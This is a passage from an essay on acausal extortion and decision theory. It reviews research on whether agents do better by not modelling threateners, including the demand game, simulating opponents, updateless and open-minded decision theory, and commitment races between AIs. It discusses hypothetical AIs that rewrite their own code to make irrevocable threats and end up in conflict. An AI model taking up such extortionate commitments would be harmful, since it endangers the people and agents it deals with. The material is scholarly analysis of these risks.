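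Responders who looked at the proposer's demand averaged over 30 points, although theory predicts that a purely self-interested proposer would leave them 1 point or less. One reason is that many of them rejected greedy demands, even though this lowered their own earnings. In the version where responders always saw the demand, 22% asked for more than was left when the proposer had demanded 65 points, and 70% did so when the proposer had demanded 80. Poulsen and Roos attribute this to concerns about fairness and reciprocity. This willingness to reject greedy demands works as a partial refusal policy, and it protected responders who knew exactly what the proposer had demanded.

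Participants needed several rounds of winning and losing money to see the value of staying uninformed. A potential victim of acausal extortion gets no practice rounds and would never learn whether declining to think about the blackmailer had helped. The demand game is also simple. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann on two competing firms, in which many participants kept waiting to see the other firm's output even though moving early was always better.

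In one respect, ignorance helps a target of extortion more than it helps a player in the demand game. Alice's ignorance gets her 5 coins only if she and Bob both expect an even split. A target who doesn't model the extorter doesn't need a shared expectation like this. If the extorter knows that she doesn't model it, its best option is not to threaten her.

### When the option to simulate an opponent helps

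In the demand game, looking takes no effort, but modeling another agent does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other, and starts with a case where this helps both sides. A saver can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the AI cooperates, they make $50,000 and share it equally. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, the saver expects to lose her money, so she keeps it in the bank.

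Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always simulated it, the company would always make it cooperate, and she would then be tempted to save the fee. In the equilibrium where they do business, the company makes the AI defect 7% of the time, and the saver simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The simulation is just worth the fee, because a 7% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $7,000. The company is indifferent between cooperating, which earns it $25,000, and defecting, which earns it $150,000 one time in six. On average, the saver gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, whereas both would gain nothing without simulation. There is still an equilibrium where she walks away.

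Kovařík and colleagues prove that, leaving aside certain ties in the payoffs, simulation that takes few resources makes such an improvement possible in every game where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, being able to simulate can hurt the simulator. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the simulator's listed first.

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
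|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the rival does better by playing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If the rival expects to be simulated, it can dictate the outcome, as in the demand game, by playing right. The simulator sees this and plays up, which gives it 1 rather than 0, and the rival gets 2 instead of 1. This outcome, which is worse for the simulator, becomes a second equilibrium when simulation is free, and it is the only equilibrium if somebody pays the simulator to simulate.

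The option to simulate the other player can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could each earn 100 from a joint project, after which one of them protects the money with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the person who sets the password refuses to start the project.

The Threat Game and Chicken are closer to extortion. They generally have one equilibrium that favors each player and another that is worse for both. Kovařík and colleagues find that letting one player pay to simulate the other removes both the equilibrium that favors the simulator and the one that is worse for both. A potential victim who can simulate her opponent would therefore lose if she would otherwise have gotten her way, but gain if the two would otherwise have ended up in the bad equilibrium.

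In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, being able to simulate the other player never hurts the simulator. Extortion isn't zero-sum, because punishing a refusal hurts both sides. If the extorter couldn't hurt itself and its victim together, it would have no such punishment to commit to, and the victim could simulate the extorter without worry.

A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do. The simulator learns only the probabilities, and the trust problem returns. In this version, the saver and the company each stand to gain $20,000, and simulation costs $2,000. The company can lower the AI's chance of cooperating from 100% to just over 83%, because a saver who has already paid for the simulation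 will still find it barely worthwhile to trust the AI. But her expected profit is then close to zero, so she can't recover the $2,000. She therefore won't simulate, and without simulation she won't trust the AI.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never makes both players better off when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, as the company in effect does. Simulation can help if the saver can choose to trust the company only partly. In their example, the company then has to keep the AI's cooperation rate at about 88%, or the saver will entrust less to it, and that rate leaves her enough profit to make simulating worthwhile. Hiding the exact choice can also help. For example, a randomly generated password is safe from this kind of simulation, so the joint project can go ahead.

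An extorter also sees its victim's move before it acts. The theorem doesn't cover extortion, however, because it assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both players, and punishing a refusal at a loss is such a response. An extorter can still lower the probability of punishment to the minimum that works. If Bob demands 10 and the punishment would cost Alice 50, he needs only a little more than a 20% chance of punishing her to make paying her better option. With the earlier figures, that cuts his expected loss on each refusal from 5 to about 1. If 30% of victims still gave in to a real commitment, committing would then be worthwhile once compliance was about 0.7 percentage points higher than for an empty threat, instead of 3.5. Randomizing therefore lets an extorter profit from victims whose models of it are even less accurate.

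All of this assumes that the simulator acts in its own best interest after seeing what the other player will do, which Kovařík and colleagues say limits how widely their results apply. In the game with the table of payoffs, the rival plays right only because the simulator will give in and play up. If the simulator were sure to play down whatever it saw, the rival would get 0 by playing right and 1 by playing left, so it would play left and the simulator would get its 2. A refusal policy removes the incentive for extortion in the same way.

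## Whether an updateless agent is safer not looking

An agent that is certain to refuse every threat shouldn't also need to avoid thinking about blackmailers, and an ideal updateless agent gains almost nothing by doing so. Ignorance matters when the agent might fail to refuse, or when it must choose its policy before it has thought of everything relevant.

### An agent that always keeps to its policy

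McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the theory as a formula. A policy *f* assigns an action to every input the agent might receive. *E* is one way that all the programs the agent cares about might run, and *U*(*E*) is how good that would be for the agent. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives to *E* if it follows *f*. The value of the policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

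summed over every possible *E*. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before it receives any input. After that it only has to look up the action for whatever input arrives.

*M* includes Bob's reaction to Alice's policy. If he threatens only people who would pay, a policy of paying makes threats more likely, and Alice counts that against paying.

Reading Bob's program can't leave an updateless Alice worse off, as long as Bob responds only to what she would do and not to whether she has read it. Without reading the program, she has to act the same way whatever it contains. She can still choose a policy of doing so if she reads it, but she can also choose a policy that varies her action with what she finds.

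In the demand game, for example, an updateless Alice could look and still ask for 5 coins whatever she saw. If Bob could predict this, he would ask for 5 as well.

The same holds for threats. A victim who always refuses gives an extorter no more reason to commit to a threat than a victim who has never thought about the threat.

In a puzzle called XOR blackmail, two agents with the same information can fare very differently. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of updateless agents, discusses it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. A reliable predictor sends Alice a letter asking for money only if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is about to strike her, or she will pay when she gets the letter. Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost her $1 million, and that the letter asks for $1,000.

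If Alice follows evidential decision theory, she pays, because paying is a sign that no disaster is coming. She therefore gets the letter in the 99% of cases where nothing is wrong, and loses $990 on average. An updateless Alice doesn't pay, because the chance of disaster is 1% whichever policy she adopts. She can safely read her mail, but the evidential Alice would be better off if someone burned it unread. The letter isn't strictly a threat, since the predictor doesn't cause the disaster, but the case shows that an agent that reacts badly to information can benefit from not having it.

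### When refusal might fail

Real agents may intend to refuse and then give in. Keep the earlier figures for the extorter's gain from compliance (*G* = 100) and its loss from punishing (*c* = 5), and suppose the victim never gives in to an extorter that hasn't committed itself. If she gives in to a real commitment with probability *a*, the earlier condition for committing becomes *aG* > (1 − *a*)*c*, which is the same as

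*a* > *c*/(*G* + *c*) = 5/105 ≈ 4.8%.

A victim who would refuse 19 times in 20 is therefore still slightly too likely to give in to be safe. If the extorter can cut its expected loss on each refusal to about 1 by punishing only some refusals at random, the threshold falls to about a 1% chance of giving in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim loses 100 if she pays and 1,000 if she refuses, because refusal is always punished.

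| Chance that she gives in | Extorter's net gain from committing | Does it commit? | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 4% | −0.8 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | Yes | 910 |
| 50% | 47.5 | Yes | 550 |
| 100% | 100 | Yes | 100 |

The victim who refuses 90% of the time does much worse than the one who always gives in, because her occasional surrender is enough to attract the threat, and she is punished each time she refuses. If she had never worked out what the extorter would do, it would have had no reason to commit to the threat, and she would have lost nothing, just as if she always refused.

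Not looking also helps the agent when she doesn't know how likely she is to give in. Hardly anyone could tell whether they would give in 4% of the time or 6%, and finding out by experiment would mean facing real threats.

The two defenses can work together even if neither is reliable. Suppose a victim tries not to study the extorter but does so 20% of the time, and gives in 20% of the time when she has studied it. Her overall chance of giving in is 4%, just under the threshold. With only one of the defenses, it would be 20%, well over the threshold. This assumes the failures are independent. A person who studies the extorter because she is frightened is probably also more likely to give in, which would make the combined figure higher.

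### Agents that have to stop computing

An ideal updateless agent can easily find its policy and keep to it. A real agent has to compute for a while before its beliefs make sense, and the results of that computation can change which policy looks best.

A standard example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that hasn't computed the digit still has a reason to adopt the policy of paying, but one that already knows the digit corresponds to heads sees only a loss of $100.

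In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy at an early stage of computation. The agent uses a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It picks a policy using the early probabilities, and the policy specifies how to use the later, better ones. The agent has to wait until its probabilities are no longer too unreliable, but pick before it learns facts it would do better to ignore. Demski calls the proposal a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the moment.

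What Bob's program does is also a mathematical fact. If Alice fixes her policy before working out that fact, she can choose to refuse because refusing makes it less likely that the program punishes anyone. If she has already proved that it will punish her, refusing seems to bring her only a loss. So a bounded updateless agent, unlike the ideal one, can benefit from not looking, at least until it fixes its policy.

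But an agent that fixes its policy before it can rule out absurd extorters might decide to give in to them. A commenter under Demski's post warned that an AI that is updateless about too much could hand control to entities "which we don't think of as existing".

### Chicken with a predictor

An agent that stops thinking early may have inaccurate probabilities, and it may also never have conceived of a possibility that matters, like a player who discovers a rule of a board game halfway through. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility after committing itself. They worry about early AI systems that feel pressure to commit before thinking carefully.

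Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses to swerve or keep going ("dare"). One driver is Alice, and the other is a predictor who foresees exactly how she will respond to either move. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees the move before making her own. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

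If the predictor has already dared, Alice is better off swerving. But if her policy is to swerve in that case, the predictor will foresee this and dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare no matter what, the predictor will swerve, and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore always dares. Swerving when the predictor dares corresponds to giving in to extortion, and the crash corresponds to the punishment.

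Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, who dares regardless of Alice's policy. They also use the label for predictors who dare by mistake or because they have misjudged her. They consider such a predictor fairly unlikely in Chicken itself but think similar cases are more plausible in bargaining, where the other side may have committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. Evolution might also have given some agents a preference for crashing.

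Let *p* be the probability Alice initially assigns to the predictor being crazy. If she always dares, she gets 0 from an ordinary predictor and −10 from a crazy one, for an average of −10*p*. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Swerving is better when *p* is greater than 1/10.

If a victim loses *K* by giving in and *L* by being punished, the same reasoning favors refusal only when *p* is below *K*/*L*. If Alice lost 1,000 in the crash instead of 10, always daring would make sense only if she were at least 99.9% sure that the predictor was ordinary. An updateless agent may therefore give in to a severe enough threat, even if it thinks almost every extorter would respond to incentives.

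### How a predictor can exploit an open mind

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. When the predictor dares anyway, it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy.

If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and dares as planned. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the best policy under that revised prior. In a deliberately unrealistic example from Macé and colleagues, she treats the two types as equally likely. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

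If Alice updated on what she had just seen, as in ordinary learning, she would swerve no matter how rare crazy predictors were, because the predictor in front of her has already dared. The open-minded Alice instead sets that observation aside and considers only how likely crazy predictors were to begin with. If she decides the probability was 5%, daring is worth −0.5 and she still dares.

An ordinary predictor can take advantage of the open-minded Alice, though. It dares because it foresees that she will then think of crazy predictors, put their probability above 10% and swerve. It isn't crazy, but it gains by making her aware that it might be. She gets −1, whereas she would have gotten 0 had she been closed-minded.

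Macé and colleagues define this kind of exploitation by two conditions. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness, and the more aware agent picks a policy that does worse against this adversary than its old one would have. They show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. In the example, when *p* is above 10%, the best policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, but the only policy that avoids exploitation is to dare.

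Macé and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent stays open-minded except where this would make it exploitable. In Chicken, that agent dares, and at *p* = 1/2 it expects −5 by its own revised beliefs, when it could have had −1. They think this compromise gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the agent that follows its revised prior and is sometimes exploited.

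Preferring open-mindedness is reasonable if Alice's revised prior is reasonable. Had she known about crazy predictors all along and given them a probability above 10%, she would have planned to swerve, and ordinary predictors would have dared just the same. Open-mindedness therefore puts her in the position of a better-informed agent. If she is closed-minded, the gap in her thinking happens to work as a commitment, which is lucky for her until she meets a crazy predictor and crashes.

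In the acausal case, Alice never sees the predictor dare, so she can become aware of that possibility only by thinking of it herself or hearing about it from other people. An ordinary extorter that predicts she will never become aware of it can't exploit her open mind. Declining to think about extorters therefore prevents this kind of exploitation, although it can't help with possibilities she has already thought of.

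### The case for a closed mind

Macé and colleagues mention three reasons an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take more computation. The agent may fear that further thought would lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. And others may respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because its policy is easier to simulate, which makes its commitment more convincing.

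The last reason is especially strong against extorters, because they may be able to change *p*, which the Chicken example treats as fixed. If open-minded agents give in whenever crazy types are common enough, an ordinary extorter gains by committing itself to punish regardless, or by building something that will. Each extorter that does this makes crazy types more common and gives open-minded agents more reason to yield. Agents who never respond to crazy types don't create this incentive.

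It is also unclear how Alice should revise her prior. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, an agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, so Alice could put crazy predictors at 1% or at 50%. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), a philosophy paper, finds that arguments that all support the same response to new evidence support several different rules for new awareness. Alice's choice to dare or swerve may thus depend on a probability that no accepted method determines, and an extorter would want her to set it high.

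But not looking only preserves the policy the agent already had, even if it is a bad one. If Alice fixed her policy while wrongly convinced that most predictors were crazy, she would go on swerving for everyone. The old policy can also stop making sense, for example when the agent discovers a rule that forbids the planned action. Macé and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the agent could switch to the nearest policy that is still possible.

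### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on agents that are updateless about logical information, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the difficulty goes beyond new possibilities. Soto wrote the post to counter the hope that superintelligences would avoid conflict simply by being updateless.

In Soto's view, every piece of information presents the same trade-off. An agent that expects to meet Omega has a reason not to learn the digit of π, because learning it would destroy the agreement between the version of itself that pays and the version that profits. But the digit might also be useful elsewhere. In Chicken, an agent that waits to see what the other driver does can always avoid a crash, but it gives the other driver control over its move. Even if the agent sees nothing, a little thought about the other driver's incentives may reveal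 enough to make swerving look best.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, the agent can no longer hold firm. Otherwise, the agent is just updateless, with all the risks of relying on early beliefs.

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of an updateless agent being afraid to learn. He wrote that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything, unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. It can read whatever it likes and respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and restated the problem: the agent has to decide, before it knows much, whether its actions may depend on a piece of information.

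That exchange comes close to answering whether an updateless agent is safer not looking. The agent is protected because its response to a threat doesn't depend on certain facts, even if it knows them. In extortion, the dangerous fact is fairly easy to identify, namely whether the extorter will really follow through. An agent could let its actions depend on everything else it learns about the world and still refuse to let them depend on that. Soto allows for such partial solutions, since agents may notice that some areas of thought are usually safe. The general trade-off remains, and here it means that the agent suffers the threatened harm from any extorter who would have followed through regardless.

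Soto also doubts that firmness works in the long run. If every agent commits early to daring in the hope that the others will back down, they all crash. An agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs resembles a gambler who maximizes average winnings and goes broke. A more flexible agent survives by adapting to what the others do, but it may lose most of its resources to bullies. Soto leaves open which effect is larger, and puts the chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness at under 50%.

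### Demski's defense of the open-minded view

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and never changes its prior can also become a victim of extorters who don't exist.

Demski imagines an agent that starts out assigning a 50% chance to being on Earth and a 50% chance to being in Lizard World. The lizards reward any agent whose policy is to act on what it has learned, as an ordinary agent would, and so to refuse to pay Omega. With the figures used earlier, a policy of paying is worth $450 if the agent is on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the agent refuses to pay when it meets Omega on Earth, even though it knows by then that it will never meet the lizards.

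If the lizards punished the agent instead of rewarding it, they would be acausal extorters. An agent that updated on evidence would disregard them once it saw that it was on Earth. The updateless agent can't, because it still judges policies by beliefs in which Lizard World was as likely as Earth. Not looking doesn't protect it, because the lizards are already in its starting beliefs. It needs to let evidence against them affect its choice of policy.

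Demski thinks any agent that can learn about the world must start with a broad range of hypotheses, some of which will be as strange as the lizards. A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that worlds punishing an action might balance worlds rewarding it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter observed that ordinary agents have a similar problem, since someone might avoid apples all their life in the hope of a reward after death. Demski answered that the problem is considerably worse for updateless agents.

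In Demski's other main example, Omega returns every week but uses the same coin toss each time. The coin landed the wrong way, so Omega asks for $100 each week. Had it landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 each week. The updateless agent pays forever, because paying every week is as good a policy as paying once. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin. Several commenters said they would happily keep paying, and he later agreed that the example persuades mainly those who already share the intuition.

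As one way out, Demski describes an updateless agent that takes evidence into account after a delay. At time *t* it chooses the policy that looks best from the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Such an agent can still pay Omega for a while, but it eventually accepts every fact it has learned and stops paying. Demski offers this as an illustration and doesn't insist that a rational agent must work this way.

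An agent like this would eventually stop obeying the lizards, but it would also eventually stop resisting real threats. Once it had fully accepted that Bob's program punishes people who don't pay, paying would look best. This doesn't matter if Bob's demand has a deadline before then. But if the demand stands forever, he only has to predict that Alice will eventually pay. An agent of this kind might benefit from never looking at Bob's program, because it would then never learn about the punishment and never have to accept it as a fact.

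In an imagined dialogue, Demski has a critic argue that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own situation only when it has a good reason, and that learning would force it to ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose people built an updateless AI but couldn't tell which of two priors matched their own beliefs. They would want the AI to find out and use the right one rather than stay at 50-50 forever. People are in much the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they ought to have.

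The critic also warns that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to be more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory. That weakens the reply somewhat, though Demski maintains that any such result depends on its assumptions.

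A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raised the harder objection that no agent can tell in advance which updates are safe. Someone might punish it for revising its prior, just as they might punish it for learning anything else. Demski was willing to assume that this rarely happens, and suggested accepting Omega's offer only some of the time. In a toy calculation, an agent with $500 faces Omega five times and maximizes the product of its money in the two branches. It does best by paying twice, which leaves it with $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other. The commenter replied that the agent still can't be both firm and flexible about any single offer.

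Demski developed this idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025), where an agent chooses its policy through bargaining among its hypotheses. If the bargaining fails, the agent acts as an ordinary learning agent would. Otherwise, it picks the policy that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gain over that fallback. This guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would under ordinary learning, so the agent can't entirely sacrifice a true hypothesis for the sake of a false one.

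The guarantee seems to make it harder for an agent to resist extorters. In Alice's game of Chicken, the fallback is to swerve when the predictor dares, which gives −1 under both hypotheses. Any policy that sometimes dares would do worse if the predictor is crazy, so the guarantee would rule it out. In this game alone, Alice would therefore swerve against every predictor, even if she thought only one in a hundred was crazy. A bargain covering many situations might let her be firm here by making up for the crazy hypothesis's loss elsewhere, but Demski hasn't worked out such a case. He regards the proposal as imperfect, partly because the bargaining breaks down when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences.

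### What not looking leaves exposed

Whether an agent does better by staying ignorant of a threat or by refusing to give in depends on the kind of extorter it faces. An ordinary extorter makes a threat only when it expects to gain from it. A crazy one punishes anyone who doesn't give in, though some crazy extorters might exempt people who never worked out the threat. The table uses the payoffs from the game of Chicken, with −1 for giving in and −10 for being punished.

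| What Alice does | Ordinary extorter | Crazy extorter | Crazy extorter that spares the ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Looks and always refuses | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Looks and always pays | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Looks and pays only crazy extorters | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Ignorance and reliable refusal do equally well against an ordinary extorter and equally badly against one that punishes everybody. They differ only in the last column, where the extorter cares whether Alice has looked. Yudkowsky allowed for this exception, and Roko's original scenario was roughly of this type, since the people most at risk were those who had thought about the argument.

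An extorter could punish only the ignorant instead of sparing them, but there is some reason to think that sparing them is more common. An extorter that originally chose its rule for profit would have exempted people it couldn't influence, because punishing them would have gained it nothing. If it then committed to that rule irrevocably, it would keep punishing people who refuse, even with no benefit to itself, and keep sparing the ignorant. Not looking may be a better defense against such an extorter than looking and refusing.

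The last row shows what Alice loses by not looking. If she could tell the types apart by reading their programs, she could refuse the ordinary extorters and pay the crazy ones. Suppose 5% of extorters are crazy, and no crazy extorter spares a victim for not having looked. Alice would then lose 0.5 on average if she never looked, 1 if she always paid, and only 0.05 if she paid just the crazy ones. Knowing that she has met a crazy extorter is worth more to her when it can do more harm.

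But once Alice pays crazy extorters, ordinary ones have a reason to become crazy, and if they all did, she would be paying everyone. She could try to pay only those that would have punished her even if nobody ever paid, and refuse any that made themselves crazy to get paid. To do that, she would have to know why each extorter is crazy, which takes far more modeling than finding out whether it will follow through.

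## Postponing the question instead of avoiding it

An agent that never studies extorters never learns which of them would punish it even if it ignored them, or why. It could instead postpone the subject until it is better prepared, much as Yudkowsky in 2010 wanted people to leave acausal trade to a future AI they could trust. But while it waits, other agents may commit to their demands.

### Why agents race to commit

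In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) traces this danger to agents who care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives they face, even ones created to exploit them. When two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can dictate terms, just as the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of Chicken.

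An agent that works out another's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second, regardless of which agent acted first in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much, although all of them would do better if everyone thought longer. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the advantage of committing early against the risk of committing foolishly, but he expects that advantage to lead them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

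He gives the example of two AIs that reprogram themselves to punish bullies heavily but disagree about what bullying is. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

These standards can give very different results. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 10 units of fuel to divide, but B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, because the most A could get is twice the most B could get. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to 11.67 units, and each sees the other as a bully. Neither can back down, though both meant only to defend themselves.

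People seldom get stuck like this, partly because they can't bind themselves so firmly. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI could make that kind of threat irrevocable by changing its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to commit to anything.

A commenter under the post objected that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, and that an agent can do the same acausally by not simulating the other side. Another participant answered that the other driver can still see the blindfold, so putting it on amounts to a commitment to act on one's existing beliefs. If that is right, declining to model an opponent is itself a move in the race, and two drivers who both wear blindfolds can still crash.

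### What Kokotajlo would have an agent put off

In a later comment under *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo suggests what he calls "infohazard management". Demski's proposal to fix a policy early left open when to do it. Kokotajlo instead divides the agent's thinking by topic. The agent makes one cautious change to itself, then keeps reasoning in general but postpones most of its thinking about what hostile agents might do.

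In a second comment, he describes the forbidden area as the details of "the bargaining landscape", especially what adversaries are likely to commit to. The agent may still study the theory of commitment races and cooperation. He also recommends studying history, since some cultures let people bind themselves by oath, and many have developed ideas of fairness that help people with different interests get along without rewarding exploiters.

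Most of this looks safe by the test used earlier, because Alice can't learn whether Bob's program punishes people who don't pay by studying how medieval oaths worked. The theory of commitment races is riskier. Kokotajlo wrote elsewhere in the thread that thinking about acausal trade is "in some sense engaging in acausal trade". If Alice already knows roughly what kind of agent Bob is, she could learn a lot about him from a general theorem about which agents make threats.

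The delay ends when the agent has "discovered & adopted bargaining strategies that have really nice properties". Kokotajlo doesn't specify the properties. Adopting the strategies matters as much as discovering them, because an agent that thinks about its adversaries before deciding how to respond exposes itself to the extortion it was trying to avoid.

Waiting has the same weakness as Demski's delayed updating when a demand has no deadline, because Bob only has to predict what Alice will do when she stops waiting. If she will still give in 10% of the time, he already has a motive to extort her, and waiting has not helped. Postponement protects her fully only against demands that expire before she thinks about them. Otherwise, it helps by giving her time to develop a better policy.

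Another agent might commit to an aggressive demand while Alice is still studying theory. She hasn't lost the race, because she doesn't know about the demand and can still choose her policy without being swayed by it. But their policies may clash when the two agents meet. Kokotajlo hopes that things will mostly work out if agents adopt this kind of restraint before they learn too much about each other. Even if every agent waited, they would still have to choose compatible policies.

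Similar agents may also have a reason to wait together. A commenter cited a 2009 remark that an agent following timeless decision theory can't simply choose to think less than its opponents, because its choice may be correlated with theirs. If Alice's haste is evidence that everyone else will be hasty too, she has a reason to be patient. The commenter still thought it would be "really hairy" to decide how long an AI should think on such grounds.

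A separate proposal delays when commitments become binding, without restricting what parties think about. Parties announce commitments that don't take effect until after a mandatory delay, when each party confirms or withdraws its own. Its author acknowledged that this would create new races. If everyone knows that Alice's commitment becomes final before Bob's, she can insist on an aggressive one and leave him to withdraw his. Parties to a purely acausal threat couldn't use the protocol because they have no way to announce commitments to each other.

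### Whether a rule against exploitation holds up

In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky wrote that only agents who "act like idiots" in the face of a commitment have commitment races. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one commits to demanding $6. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it committed.

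The same rule works for any demand *d* above $5, if he agrees with a probability just below 5/*d*. In pure extortion, the fair payment is presumably zero, so the rule must leave the extorter no profit. With the earlier figures, Alice could then give in at most about 4.8% of the time. She can adopt such a rule without knowing anything about a particular extorter, which makes it a natural thing to settle during the delay.

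Kokotajlo imagines building this resistance into an agent as a classifier that checks every plan and blocks any that would let someone exploit the agent. He thinks the classifier might block too much and hurt the agent's performance, or that an adversary with a detailed simulation of the agent might search for a trick that gets past it. To counter such a search, he tentatively suggests that the classifier also treat anything resembling its product as exploitation.

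A commenter who had worked on ways to limit the damage from failed bargaining wasn't convinced that the rule could be robust. The rule discourages exploiters who respond to incentives, but an exploiter can reason the same way the defender does. The exploiter may conclude that compromising would weaken its bargaining position, and adopt an equally stubborn rule against settling for what the defender considers fair. It may even refuse to revise its beliefs about the defender for the same reason.

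Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, any more than a rock can, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. Others could still hurt the agent at a loss to themselves. The commenter agreed but called the first point "kind of trivially true". The important question is how often refusal leads to punishment. The punisher needn't be stupid, since it may have committed to punishing refusals when that commitment looked profitable.

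Another commenter quoted a 1984 passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit described such an accident. Two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave gains freedom by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. The master then briefly forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore that particular threat.

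The frequency of stubborn exploiters is therefore crucial, as was the frequency of the "crazy" predictors that Macé and colleagues discuss. Kokotajlo sees some reason for optimism. Bullying works when everyone else calculates consequences, but it leads to damaging fights when many others have defenses, and real agents usually acquire defenses from evolution or culture before they learn to calculate consequences. The skeptical commenter also expected extreme commitments to be rare, because an agent would need unusual values and little to lose. Both still considered the problem serious.

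Even fair-minded agents can disagree about what is fair. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, replied to Yudkowsky that many games have several outcomes that look fair, and that agents in a commitment race lack shared knowledge of each other when they choose. Yudkowsky's graded refusals limit the damage from such disagreements. If Bob sincerely believes he deserves $6 of $10 and Alice believes in an even split, they reach a deal about five times in six. Bob averages almost $5 and Alice about $3.33, so they waste about a sixth of the money. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which used heavy punishments, went to war over a similar difference.

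Another commenter pointed out that Bob could move up a level and punish Alice according to how far her idea of fairness is from his, which would give her a reason to adopt his. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated, and that such attempts will fail. The commenter thought this already assumed a particular idea of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences would share it if their early beliefs shape what seems fair to them.

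Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no first-principles solution either and had only described properties that such a solution would need.

### The claim that a superintelligence could easily do it

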